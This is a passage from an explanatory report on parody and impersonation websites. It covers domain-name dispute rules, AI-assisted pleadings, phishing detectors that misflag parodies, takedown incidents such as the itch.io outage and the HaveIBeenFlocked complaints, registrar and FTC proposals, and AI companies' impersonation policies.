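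WIPO and ICA report that registrants have won some 7,000 cases. They also report totals of almost 80,000 cases at WIPO alone and over 125,000 across all providers. Registrants have won about one case in eleven if the 7,000 are WIPO's, or one in eighteen if they cover every provider. Neither rate shows how many losing registrants had a good defence that the panel never heard.

WIPO made another change in 2026 that affects anonymous critics. A complainant who withdraws before WIPO formally notifies the registrant now gets much more of the fee back. Com Laude presents this as a benefit for companies that discover, once the registrar reveals the registrant's name, that they have complained about a licensee or someone else with a right to the address. The refund also makes it cheaper to file a complaint to learn who runs a critical website, and then withdraw the complaint. The critic might then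 never get the chance to defend the site.

### Pleadings and evidence written by AI

AI may lead more registrants to respond to complaints, because a chatbot can turn an angry paragraph into a structured response in seconds for free. Meuwissen, in *From AI-Generated Complaints to Hallucinated Precedents and AI-Generated Evidence*, thinks AI-assisted responses could eventually become the norm. This would help parodists who can't afford a lawyer, but panellists would have more to read and much more to check.

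Complainants have caused some of the worst problems. A 2025 complaint over upscaleavenues.com cited several decisions that did not exist and others that did not support its argument. The panellist said AI use was "the most charitable interpretation". He denied the complaint and found reverse domain name hijacking, the UDRP's term for abusing the process to try to take someone's domain name. In another case, over disabilitypridenm.org, the complainant misquoted its own evidence and relied on sections of WIPO's guide that did not support its points. The panel could not tell whether the cause was AI, carelessness or an attempt to mislead, and found all three equally troubling.

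Some registrants also seem to have relied on AI when defending their domain names. The registrant of temu.ai claimed both that he had chosen the name for a project analysing aerial images, because "temu" meant "special eye", and that he had bought it as an investment. According to Raheja's *Business Divorce Dressed Up as Cybersquatting Ends in RDNH Finding*, the panellist, John Swinson, suggested that one of the registrant's legal arguments might have come from an AI system without anyone checking its relevance. Swinson ordered the transfer of the domain. In a dispute over moelisai.com and moelisglobal.com, the registrant produced two business plans, probably written largely by AI, but no evidence of spending, development or marketing. The panel did not believe that the business was real.

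AI evidence can also help the party that uses it. In a case over payshap.com, the complainant submitted a ChatGPT query asking what people associated with the word "payshap", the answer, and search results for a particular place and period. The panel accepted this as the kind of evidence it would expect. WIPO's guide now warns that including the prompts and results can affect how credible AI-assisted material is. In a case over arcelgroup.com, the panellist was unlikely to trust an apparently machine-written response without seeing the prompt and knowing that someone had checked the output.

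For a satirist, the safest response to a domain-name complaint is short and in the first person, with dated drafts attached. Meuwissen notes that a formal third-person tone is one of the signs of AI writing in a response from someone without a lawyer. The registrant who won the creart.ai case represented itself and had records from the code-hosting site GitHub that showed work on its design tool from the month it bought the name. A panel held the registrant of bdö.com responsible for a website that a registrar's AI tool had generated after the purchase. If a website builder adds a fake address or login box to a parody, the parody's owner will likewise be responsible.

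AI speeds up the parties' work much more than the panellists'. Under WIPO's guidance, panellists may use AI for administrative help, but they must decide each case themselves and should not put confidential material into tools without clear safeguards. If checking citations took one extra hour per case, WIPO's panellists would together spend about 6,300 more hours a year on it, the full-time work of more than three people.

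### Proposals for reform

The WIPO-ICA team published its final report on 2 December 2025. Its 16 experts, including panellists, lawyers, a brand owner and a domain investor, consulted 28 others and received 80 public comments. They found no need to rewrite the UDRP, and sorted their proposals by how likely the wider ICANN community was to accept them.

Several proposals that all 16 supported would help a parodist who misses her email. Every registrar would have to send its own notice of a complaint to all the customer's addresses it has, because people are more likely to trust a company they already deal with. This would cost very little. The team also wants to require both parties' consent before a complainant can withdraw, so that a registrant could insist on a ruling. This rule would limit the use of complaints to unmask critics only if it also applied before the registrant received formal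 notice, when the registrant may not know about the complaint.

One proposal is for ICANN to use part of its registration fees to support the complaint system, for example by lowering filing fees for small organisations. One cent for each registration or renewal would raise about $2 million a year. At $1,500 each, that would pay for about 1,300 complaints, enough to cover about an eighth of the Outsider domains. The money would do more good helping registrants who can't afford to defend themselves.

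The team also agreed in principle on an appeals procedure, but not on its details. Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, already allows appeals, and in 2024 parties appealed only 4 of 237 decided cases. An appeal would be especially useful to a critic in a country whose courts will not hear a challenge to a panel's decision.

The proposal that matters most for volume is a faster procedure for certain cases. The options include short summary decisions, a fast track for brands that cybersquatters target repeatedly, and suspension without a panel when the registrant does not respond. WIPO suggested something like the last option in 2009. It would solve most of the volume problem described above, because few thieves would respond. But it would also take a satirist's site offline, before anyone had reviewed it, if she missed an email. The team would let a registrant lift the suspension by responding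 later, which helps. The procedure should also require evidence that the site collects passwords or payments, which most phishing pages do and very few parodies do.

The UDRP mostly doesn't cover the part of a web address before the first dot. This gap particularly affects AI-built sites, because website builders often publish a customer's page under their own domain, such as brackenford.example.com. The team suggested requiring companies that give out such addresses to include the UDRP in their customers' contracts. Until they do, a brand owner has to complain to the builder.

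On free speech, the team could not agree whether the policy's wording needed to change. They recommended further discussion and perhaps a written summary of how panels should treat such cases. None of the 16 members represented non-commercial users, although some of the outside experts did. Their agreement is still useful evidence because brand owners and domain investors often disagree, but that evidence is weakest on the questions that matter most to critics.

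ICANN would have to adopt most of these changes, and it works slowly. In 2011 it decided to review the UDRP. It finished the first phase, mainly on the URS and other protections for new suffixes, in 2020, but five years later it had not put all the recommendations into effect. The second phase, on the UDRP itself, had not begun when the WIPO-ICA team reported. In May 2026 WIPO expected work on the second phase's terms of reference to start sometime that year. WIPO calls the review "a matter of serious concern", and because it handles more UDRP cases than any other provider, it has an interest in keeping control of how the policy develops. WIPO's own expedited track needed no change to ICANN's rules and was available within months of the report.

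## Automated detection and the mistaken removal of parody

Courts and domain-name panels see only a small share of lookalike sites. Software finds many of the others, and a host, registrar or platform removes them after a notice, sometimes before anyone has read the page.

### From a new address to a removed page

Suppose the customer who mocks Brackenford Bank publishes her parody at brackenfordsucks.com, with a non-working copy of the bank's login box. The bank pays a brand-protection company to look for fake sites.

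The company's software first collects candidates by searching lists of newly registered domain names and new social-media accounts for the bank's name or something close to it. The candidates include her address and the website of a bakery in a village called Brackenford.

The program then opens each page and compares it with a reference file on the bank. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) describes what detectors of this kind compare, including logos, pages that ask for passwords and lists of verified domains. Some also consult search engines or a language model. Under the usual rule, described in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), the program identifies the brand that the page presents itself as and classifies the page as phishing if the address doesn't belong to that brand.

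Most detectors produce a score and act only when it exceeds a threshold. Phishpedia, a research detector that looks for copied logos, requires a confidence of 0.87. A lower threshold would catch more phishing sites but also flag more legitimate ones. Some companies have a person check the results that exceed the threshold.

The company next sends the host, registrar or platform a notice that gives a reason, such as trademark infringement or phishing. Registrars treat phishing reports as far more urgent than trademark complaints.

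Finally, the recipient decides whether to remove the page, put a warning in front of it or do nothing. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, says on its blog that its investigators used to review every phishing report themselves. It has since automated much of that work.

### Why a good parody looks like a clone

Phishing detectors usually flag a page that looks like a known site but has a different address, and almost any successful parody of a website fits that description. A parody of a bank's site has to use the bank's name, colours and logo to be recognised, and it can't be hosted at the bank's own address. The closer the likeness, the higher the phishing score. More accurate image matching would not help, because the resemblance is real and the parody needs it.

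Research on Instagram shows that resemblance alone can mislead. In *Impersonation on Social Media*, Zarei, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2020) collected about 2,200 accounts that resembled those of politicians, athletes and musicians, and sorted them into fans and bots. The fan accounts were much closer to the originals, with average similarity scores of 0.49 for usernames and 0.71 for photos, against 0.13 and 0.17 for the bots. Similarity was one of the features used to form the groups, which exaggerates the gap, but they also checked most of the profiles by hand.

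*How Impersonators Exploit Instagram to Generate Fake Engagement?* (Zarei, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2020) sorted 3,800 accounts that a similarity test had flagged as impersonators. Fan pages made up 54%, ordinary users 34% and bot-like accounts 12%. If a platform had removed all of them, most of the accounts lost would have been fan pages.

AI-built phishing pages create the opposite problem, because many of them don't copy the logo. In Ji and colleagues' *PhishGen* study, 84.4% of the pages reproduced the brand's name or other text, but only 18.2% reproduced its logo. Phishpedia, which relies on logos, flagged just 15.5% of the working phishing pages. A phishing page can work with a plain login form and the bank's name in text, while a satirist who wants people to recognise the target has a good reason to include the logo. A logo detector could therefore miss most AI-built phishing pages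 and still flag parodies.

To tell the two apart, a program has to look beyond resemblance.

| What the program can check | Fake bank page | Brackenford parody | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's name in the address | Often | Yes | Only if the program also considers the rest of the address, such as "sucks" |
| Logo, colours and layout | Copied | Copied | No |
| An address the bank doesn't own | Yes | Yes | No |
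| A box for passwords or card numbers | Often | Yes, because the website builder copied it | A little |
| Where the typed data goes | To the thief | Nowhere | A lot, though thieves can hide it |
| The text | Plausible | Absurd | A lot, if the program recognises the joke |
| Other sites by the same person | Perhaps hundreds of fake pages | Perhaps other satire | Somewhat, but a first-time satirist has none |

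Exempting every page without a login form from removal would protect most parodies, but it would also spare many phishing pages. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, examined 19,131 real phishing pages from 2024 and found login forms on only about half. Some of the others may have asked for a password on a later screen.

### Can software recognise a joke?

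In a 2020 study of political parody on Twitter, Maronikolakis and colleagues collected 131,666 tweets, about half from accounts parodying politicians and half from real politicians. They tested whether language models could tell the two apart, using politicians whose tweets the models had not seen in training. They hid the account names and profile descriptions, since the word "parody" in either would have made the task trivial. The best model was right 90% of the time.

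The model relied mostly on style. The parodists used "I", "me", "don't" and "dude" more often, while the politicians used "our", "today" and "meeting" more. This made humorous politicians and deadpan parodists hard to classify. The model labelled a real tweet by Barack Obama as parody because it teased Senate leaders that summer was almost over, and it labelled a parody of Mitt Romney as real because the tweet sounded like a campaign slogan.

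The balanced test also makes the model's parody labels look more reliable than they would be if parody were rare. The model's scores imply that it wrongly labelled about 9% of real tweets as parody. If one tweet in twenty were a parody, only roughly a third of the tweets it labelled as parody would be parodies.

*FanChuan* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a more realistic proportion of parody, which makes up a small minority of the 21,210 comments in its seven Chinese and English collections. Most models had F1 scores between 10% and 50%. The F1 score combines the share of parodies that a model finds with the share of its parody labels that are correct. Showing a model what the comment was replying to helped a great deal, but models that reason at length before answering did no better than others.

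The commenters in *FanChuan* were mocking an opinion by pretending to hold it, such as the belief that a boyfriend should hand over his salary, which is a different kind of imitation from copying a bank. The models are also older than today's best. The finding about context is probably the most durable, because people can't always tell a joke from sincere extremism either when they see only an exaggerated comment.

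Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025), in *WISE*, trained ten fairly small models to separate satire from fake news in 20,000 Reddit post titles, and the best reached 87.6% accuracy. This is close to the distinction a host needs to make. But the fake news consisted of misleading and manipulated content, and they left out the original dataset's "imposter content" category, which is the one most like a cloned website.

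Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, tested models on sentences from Romanian news and satire with words from four other languages mixed in. They removed the names of people and organisations so that models could not learn which names tend to appear in jokes. With extra training, the best model had an average F1 score of 77.5% across satire and factual news, and 72.6% on a smaller set that people had checked. GPT-5 mini, without extra training, scored 69.5%.

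Smădu and colleagues also mention earlier research in which satire detectors had learned to recognise the publication instead of the humour. Such a detector would protect The Onion but not a water customer publishing her first joke.

### Can software recognise phishing without catching parody?

Ji and Kim compared language models with specialist detectors on their phishing pages and on 243 genuine sites. They gave each language model the page's address, screenshot and code. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, caught 93.9% of the phishing pages. It wrongly flagged seven of the genuine sites (2.9%) and was unsure about another 22%.

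The specialist detectors made fewer false alarms but missed far more phishing. PhishIntention looks for a login form as well as a copied logo, a rule that would roughly suit parodies that copy a logo but don't ask visitors to log in. It wrongly flagged one genuine site but missed about seven in ten phishing pages, partly because many had no login form.

GPT-4.1's explanations for its false alarms suggest that it would also flag the Brackenford parody. All seven cited a request for personal data, a mismatch and a suspicious address, and a parody with a copied login box has all three. The model is also good at the first step of the usual rule, identifying the brand, which it did correctly from a screenshot in about 94% of the phishing cases. It would very likely recognise Brackenford Bank in the parody and then find that the address is wrong.

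None of these studies reports how the detectors treat parody websites. Ji and Kim's harmless examples were the brands' own sites. *Adaptive Linguistic Prompting (ALP) Enhances Phishing Webpage Detection* (2025) used 311 harmless brand pages and 289 phishing pages. In *PhishDebate* (2025), several AI agents debate a page, including one that looks for brand impersonation, and a judge agent classifies it as either phishing or legitimate, so a parody has to be put in one of those two categories.

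Hard negatives are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. Parody sites, fan sites and complaint sites would all be good hard negatives for a phishing detector. However, the phishing tests apparently include no parodies, and the satire studies include no websites. A detector can therefore score very well in both kinds of research without anyone knowing how many parodies it would remove.

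### A worked example with 100,000 sites

Even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a program finds 100,000 sites that match well-known brands in some way. Of these, 1,000 are impersonations, 500 are parodies, and 98,500 are other lawful sites, such as shops and news pages. The program catches 99% of the impersonations but wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary sites and 40% of the parodies. These numbers are illustrative, and the 40% is a guess because there seems to be no published measurement.

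| Kind of site | Number | Share flagged | Sites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonations | 1,000 | 99% | 990 |
| Parodies | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Other lawful sites | 98,500 | 1% | 985 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 2,175 |

Of the 2,175 sites the program flagged, only 990, or 46%, are impersonations. If hosts removed every flagged site, they would also take down 200 parodies and 985 ordinary sites. A parody would still be forty times as likely as an ordinary site to be removed by mistake.

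The program's maker could advertise it as 98.8% accurate, since it classifies 98,805 of the 100,000 sites correctly. Even if it wrongly flagged every parody, its accuracy would fall only to 98.5%. Parodies are too rare to change the overall figure much, so a buyer who wants to know what share of them the program wrongly flags has to ask for that number separately.

The example is also more favorable to the program than some measurements. With GPT-4.1's results from Ji and Kim's test, and the same guess for parodies, the program would flag nearly 4,000 sites, fewer than a quarter of them impersonations, and leave almost 22,000 more undecided. This calculation rests on only seven errors in 243 sites, but it shows how quickly a few extra percentage points add up.

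A detector's score can depend on the share of phishing examples in the test. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026), GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.785 when 10% of the web addresses were phishing and 0.559 when 1% were. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), a study of phishing emails, warns that its scores come from a test with nearly equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails and may not carry over to other collections.

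False-alarm rates can also change outside the laboratory. *CyberCane* (2026) set email detectors to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate messages, then tested them on a different kind of legitimate mail. They wrongly flagged it at 9 to 94 times that rate. If website detection worsened even by the low end of that range, the program in the example would wrongly flag 8,865 ordinary sites, and only about one flagged site in ten would be an impersonation.

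### How one fan page took down itch.io

In December 2024 itch.io, a marketplace for independent video games, went offline because of a complaint about one page. It was a page someone had made about *Funko Fusion*, a game based on the toy company Funko's figures. Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024) sets out the competing accounts.

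Funko described the page as "imitating the Funko Fusion development website". Leaf Corcoran, who founded itch.io, thought it was a fan page, with screenshots and links to the official site. BrandShield, a brand-protection company working for Funko, said its "AI-driven platform" had identified the abuse. According to Corcoran, BrandShield sent separate reports of "fraud and phishing" to itch.io's host, Linode, and its registrar, iwantmyname.

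Corcoran removed the page, disabled the account and told both companies. Linode closed the case, but the registrar didn't answer. Five or six days after the reports arrived, all of itch.io went offline because its domain name was put on hold. Corcoran suspected that nobody had closed the registrar's ticket and an automatic system had then acted on it. TechPowerUp reported that the outage lasted about eight hours. The site was back on the morning of 9 December.

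BrandShield said it had asked only for the removal of one page, and blamed the service providers for the rest. That is a fair point about the outage, but it doesn't explain why BrandShield alleged fraud and phishing. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* noted that neither seemed to apply. Corcoran thought BrandShield had chosen those words to get a faster response than a copyright or trademark complaint would.

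The mistake did much more damage because a registrar can only switch off an entire domain name, with everything under it, while a host can delete a single page. AI website builders that publish customers' pages under their own domain, as itch.io does, run the same risk. If Larkmere Water's software reported the Leakmere page to the builder's registrar as phishing, thousands of unrelated customers could lose their sites, and the builder would have a strong incentive to remove the next parody at the first complaint.

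### Phishing complaints against HaveIBeenFlocked

HaveIBeenFlocked is a critical site, not a parody. Flock sells licence plate readers to American police forces, some of which released their search records without removing the plate numbers. The site's creator, Cris van Pelt, made those records searchable. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that Flock responded by complaining to his web hosts, claiming that he had violated its intellectual property and put officers in danger.

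Van Pelt (2025) gives his own account of the complaints in *Flock and Cyble*. On 16 December 2025 Cloudflare, then his host, put a phishing warning in front of the site and sent him a report from Cyble, a security company that sells takedown services. In the report, Cyble accused the site of using a client's trademark "in order to disguise or phish the general public". He moved the site to Hetzner, a German host, and Cyble complained there too.

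HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock's Censorship Gambit Fails at Cloudflare (Part V)* (2026) reports that Cloudflare granted Van Pelt's appeal on 8 January 2026, after 23 days, and removed the warning. Cloudflare also found insufficient evidence for a separate complaint that the site disclosed sensitive personal information. Van Pelt had sent Cloudflare an email in which Flock told its customers that such websites were using public records.

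This mistake may not have been automated. Van Pelt notes that a Cyble executive signed the complaints, and he found no sign that the company's automated system had flagged the site. As of the end of December, he had also not seen confirmation that Flock was Cyble's client. It is unclear whether anyone at Cloudflare looked at the page before the warning went up. Either way, Cloudflare restricted the site in response to a complaint containing the word "phish", and the examination came afterwards.

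A lawyer's letter, by contrast, has no effect on a website until the owner gives in or a judge rules. EFF's *Flock Safety C&D to DeFlock.me* records one that Flock's lawyers sent to DeFlock.me, another critical site. The site's owner refused the demand. A company that wants a critic offline quickly therefore has a reason to prefer a phishing report.

### How an owner can get a site back

The owner first has to find out who acted, because a host, a registrar, a social-media platform and a browser's warning list each have their own appeals process. A good appeal answers the specific accusation with evidence, as Van Pelt did with a document from the company he was criticising. The Brackenford satirist could send a screenshot of her headline and show that the login box doesn't send data anywhere.

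Moving the site can be quicker than appealing. Van Pelt could change hosts because he controlled the domain name and could point it to another company's servers. This doesn't work if the registrar has suspended the name or if the parody exists only at a website builder's address. A satirist who expects trouble should register her own domain name with a company other than her web host and keep a copy of the site.

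The law gives website owners less help with mistaken phishing reports than with copyright disputes. In the United States, someone whose material is removed after a copyright notice can send a counter-notice, and the host normally restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Phishing reports have no equivalent procedure, so the owner depends on the host's own rules. Owners in the EU can at least rely on the Digital Services Act's rules on giving reasons for removals and handling complaints.

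Suing the complainant is possible but seldom practical. Van Pelt mentions tortious interference, a claim that someone wrongfully disrupted another person's contract, here his contract with his host. Hosting contracts usually let the company suspend a site it suspects of phishing, so it may be hard to show that anyone broke the contract. A free parody also earns nothing, so its creator has little loss to claim.

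Publicity often works better. Corcoran couldn't reach his registrar by email at night, so he posted about the outage on social media, and itch.io's users spread the story. Few satirists have an audience that large, and they can't build one with a parody that is offline.

A site owner may never learn how a case ended. Van Pelt last wrote to Hetzner on 30 December and got no reply. He eventually removed the notice about the dispute from his homepage without knowing whether the complaint was still open, according to his account in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Takedown Notice Banner*.

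### The case for automation

The strongest argument for automated detection is speed. A warning is useful only if it appears before the visitor types a password, as *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) points out. The study's detector takes about 100 milliseconds and is 92% accurate. No person could check a page that fast, and a single phishing kit can produce hundreds of pages a day.

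Leaving impersonations up also does a lot of harm. If each of the 990 impersonations in the worked example collected 20 passwords a day, they would collect 19,800 a day in total. Most people would accept losing 200 parodies for a few days to prevent that, provided the parodies came back. Removing them permanently is much harder to justify, and so is restoring them only after the news they joked about has passed.

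Software also makes human review practical. At five minutes a site, one person would need about four years of full-time work to check all 100,000 sites, but only 181 hours, or four and a half weeks, to check the 2,175 flagged ones. A company that says it doesn't have the resources to look at each site before sending a notice is objecting to a few minutes of work per notice.

Those minutes need not delay urgent cases. A host could immediately block any page that sends passwords or card numbers to a stranger, and have a person look at the rest before removing anything. Most parodies would then get a human reader, and a satirist could guarantee one by deleting the login box. The rule would help ordinary businesses less, since genuine login pages also collect passwords. According to the computer-vision study, when a bank redesigns its login page, the detector can raise false alarms for the bank's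 own customers until its reference images are updated. Hosts would still need a quick way to correct those errors.

Replies deserve the same priority as complaints. Corcoran had removed the *Funko Fusion* page days before itch.io went offline, so the registrar would have had no reason to suspend the site if anyone there had read his email.

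## Who should be responsible for AI-made impersonation

The registrar that took itch.io offline went too far, but brand owners and fraud agencies complain far more often that registrars do too little. They want the companies that sell web addresses, supply AI tools and carry posts to stop lookalikes sooner, ideally before anyone sees them. Each of their proposals would give a company a reason to turn customers away, often without knowing whether they are satirists or fraudsters.

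### What registrars already have to do

Since 5 April 2024, domain registrars have had to act promptly on "actionable evidence" of phishing. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations* defines phishing as tricking a victim into revealing sensitive information, such as account numbers or passwords. The duty also covers malware, networks of infected computers, secret redirection to fraudulent sites, and spam that spreads any of these, but trademark infringement and mockery are not on the list.

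One of ICANN's examples concerns a five-day-old domain that shows only what looks like a large bank's login screen. Someone is sending people the address in messages that ask them to unlock their accounts, and the registrar suspends the domain within two business days. A careful registrar would leave the parody at brackenfordsucks.com alone. It would also be new and have a copied login box, but its homepage is full of jokes and nobody is texting the bank's customers.

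In another example, the phishing page sits on one franchisee's part of a car company's domain. Suspending the domain would also take every other franchisee's pages offline, so the registrar asks the owner to remove the phishing page instead. The same approach would have kept itch.io online.

ICANN had opened 463 investigations under these rules and issued four formal breach notices by December 2025, according to its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). By April 2026 there had been nearly 530 investigations, which had contributed to action against more than 25,000 domains, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). That total is modest given that Group-IB linked 10,000 domains to the Outsider kit alone, although registrars also suspend many domains without prompting from ICANN.

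ICANN does sanction registrars, but slowly. Hedlund (2026), writing on ICANN's behalf to the Estonian registrar behind Trustname.com, complained that it had suspended domains imitating banks and a tax agency only after ICANN intervened, several weeks after the first reports. ICANN sent the company four breach notices between June and August and ended its accreditation from 11 September, according to CADE's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (2026).

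### Checking a caught customer's other domains

A registrar that catches a customer phishing on one domain does not currently have to check the customer's other domains. In August 2026, a working group of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the ICANN body that makes policy for suffixes such as .com, proposed changing this. GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) would require a registrar with evidence of abuse on one domain to check associated domains, identified by signs such as a shared account, similar names or shared technical infrastructure. The registrar would need to use only information it can reasonably reach, and domains that hackers had taken over would not trigger the duty.

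Suppose a thief holds 40 fake bank domains in one account, and victims report a different one every two days. If the registrar removes only the domains people report, the last one stays online for 80 days and the 40 domains are online for a combined 1,640 days. If the registrar responds to the first report by removing them all by the fourth day, the total is at most 160 days. At 20 stolen passwords per domain per day, the thief gets 32,800 passwords in the first case and at most 3,200 in the second.

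A thief could avoid much of this by spreading the domains across registrars, because the proposal does not require registrars to check with each other. In *Moving Beyond Associated Domain Checks*, Alvarez and Hughes, who work for a security company and a coalition of rights holders, call for ICANN to go further and ban short-term leasing of domains. ICANN is also considering limits on new customers' access to bulk-registration tools, which its *Preliminary Issue Report on a PDP on DNS Abuse* (2025) links to the spread of abuse.

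Parody should never trigger the check, since it is not on ICANN's list of abuses. But if a registrar mistook the login box on a satirist's site for phishing, it would also check her other domains, perhaps for a photography business and a tenants' campaign. The draft tells registrars to investigate before acting and not to assume that shared details mean shared control, but none of its eight recommendations gives her a way to appeal.

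This omission is strange because people on both sides asked for some recourse. The ICANN Business Constituency (2026) supported mandatory checks with a time limit, along with safeguards and recourse for registrants. NCSG (2025), the group that represents non-commercial users, wanted registrants to be told and given a real chance to respond. Governments replied that remedies were outside the working group's remit, according to GNSO's *DNS Abuse PDP1* (2026), a transcript of its May meeting. Others thought the existing contract already raised the question. It does, but mandatory checks would multiply the effect of mistakes as well as correct decisions.

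Abuse may be concentrated enough for a narrower approach. *Interisle Study Presented to ICANN Government Advisory Committee* reports that 88% of registrations at one registrar were malicious. Farzaneh (2026), writing on the working group's mailing list, objects that calling a domain malicious because it appears on block lists relies on third-party rumour. The objection is sound when a registrar is deciding about one customer, but it matters less for a figure as high as 88%, which would justify an audit even if many of the block-list entries were wrong.

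CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals* (2026) reports that the working group took comments for 40 days and planned to start reviewing them at ICANN's meeting in Bali. The final version of the proposals will need approval from the GNSO's council and ICANN's board.

### The FTC's proposal for toolmakers

The FTC's impersonation rule covers the person who poses as a bank but not the company that supplied the software. In 2022 the agency proposed to also forbid providing the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation. Of the 22 commenters who addressed the idea, most supported it, but many feared that it would apply to suppliers who did not know what their customers were doing. The revised proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), covered only those who supply goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that someone will use them for unlawful impersonation.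 The FTC gave the example of an AI platform that creates images, video or text. Legal Dive noted that payment companies could also have been liable.

Supporters argued that many scammers are abroad, beyond the reach of American courts, but buy services from American companies. State attorneys general thought a company should be responsible for giving substantial help to a fraud it should have known about.

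The FTC's legal basis was narrower than that, because its general statute, unlike the telemarketing statute, does not let it pursue those who assist a violation. It relied on older cases holding that giving someone the means to commit fraud is also illegal. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit, replied that those cases require the supplier to pass on a false statement, and that the FTC's evidence contained no examples of this. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, warned that companies would stop developing products that fraudsters might misuse. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI, criticized the "reason to know" standard but supported protecting individuals from impersonation.

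In December 2024 the FTC announced in the Federal Register (2024) that it would not proceed with the toolmaker provision "at this time". Its hearing the next month concerned only the impersonation of individuals. A year later the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that it had accused of supplying the means to produce fake reviews. Mondaq (2025) reports that the agency did so to follow the Trump administration's AI policy. The FTC still has some interest in intermediaries, and in September 2026 it requested comments on advertising platforms.

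The older cases suggest that a sensible rule would cover only products designed to deceive. Outsider's templates already imitated well-known organisations, so the kit's makers supplied the false statement. A general website builder starts with an empty page, and any false statement comes from the customer. The rule would therefore cover the kit but not the builder, and it would not stop a thief from giving the builder a screenshot of a bank's website to copy.

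A "reason to know" standard would cover that thief's supplier, but possibly the satirist's too. If a public warning like Okta's report on the v0 tool gave the tool's maker reason to know, the company could be liable for any later fraud, and its simplest defence would be to refuse screenshots of other people's sites. Parody is lawful under the FTC's rule, but the company has to decide whether to build a page before it sees how the customer uses it.

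### Knowledge in trademark law

American trademark law already holds some suppliers responsible for their customers' infringement. In *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), a case about lookalike drug capsules, the Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark.

The wording is close to the FTC's, but *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) shows that liability depends heavily on what a company has to know. Tiffany, the jeweller, proved that a substantial share of the "Tiffany" silver on eBay was counterfeit and that eBay knew of the general problem. The Second Circuit held that this was not enough because eBay had to know about particular listings, and it removed those promptly when Tiffany reported them. The court added that a company may not deliberately avoid finding out.

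Responsibility also depends on control. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a domain registrar liable for domain names that infringed Lockheed Martin's "Skunk Works" mark, because the registrar merely connected names to computers. In 2011 it upheld a web host's liability for ignoring repeated notices about sites selling fake Louis Vuitton goods. An AI builder that also hosts its customers' pages looks much more like the web host.

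Under *Tiffany*, Brackenford Bank could not sue a builder merely because other customers had copied other banks. After a notice about a particular fake login page, the builder would have to act or risk liability. This rule works well against the fraudster's page, except that somebody has to find the page before they can notify the builder.

With the parody, the builder learns from the bank's notice that the page exists and that the bank objects, but not that the page infringes. A builder that reviews the page and reasonably concludes that it is a joke should have a good defence, though deleting the page is still cheaper than arguing.

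AI complicates the comparison with eBay, whose staff never saw the jewellery. A model that copies a bank's homepage processes the bank's name, the customer's instructions and the finished form. Goldman thought the judge in the case about Meta's advertising tool skipped the question of whether a company "knows" what its model has processed. If courts decide that it does, *Tiffany* would protect AI builders much less than it protected eBay.

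### What AI companies forbid

AI companies' terms are in some ways stricter than any of these laws, and the companies word their bans on impersonation differently. The table shows how three of these bans would apply to the satirical video of Larkmere Water's chief executive in an overflowing bath.

| Policy | What it forbids | The bath video |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Impersonating a person or organisation without consent or legal right | Allowed where the law allows it, so a reviewer has to know the law |
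| Google, December 2024 | Impersonating a person without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive | Allowed, because she does not want to deceive anyone |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about whether it is authentic | Allowed if the absurdity is obvious; the calm version about unsafe water probably is not |

Google's wording is the best for parodists because it requires an intention to deceive. Google may also make exceptions for artistic work, but does not promise to. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, went further by listing parody and political speech among the non-commercial reasons for cloning a voice without permission. In January 2024 a consultant used its software to fake Joe Biden's voice in calls telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The exception did not cause this fraud, which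 ElevenLabs already banned, and the company reportedly suspended the account afterwards.

Website builders tend to have blunter rules. Wix forbids customers to impersonate any person or entity, and a hurried reviewer could apply that ban to almost any close parody.

Enforcing such terms when a customer types a request can favour people who lie. A satirist might write "make a parody of Brackenford Bank's homepage", which names a bank and announces an imitation. A thief might say he works for the bank and needs a test copy of its login page. A filter that looks for brand names will stop both, while one that relies on the customer's stated purpose will stop only the satirist. Where the page's form sends its data is a more reliable sign of theft, and the website builder can often check this when the customer publishes the page.

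### Verifying the real organisation

Platforms could also mark the genuine account and let people distrust the rest. Nobody would then need to decide whether a copy was funny.

Twitter showed how this can fail in November 2022, when it began selling its blue verification badge for $8 a month without checking who the buyers were. Someone bought one for an account that looked like the drug company Eli Lilly's and announced that insulin was free. Eli Lilly had to apologise, and Twitter stopped selling the badge within days. The post was a good joke about drug prices, but readers could no longer rely on a missing badge to warn them that the account was fake.

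Even honest verification depends on people noticing when it is missing. Browsers used to show a company's legal name beside the address of a site that had passed extra identity checks. Google removed the name from Chrome in 2019, after experiments found that people behaved much the same without it.

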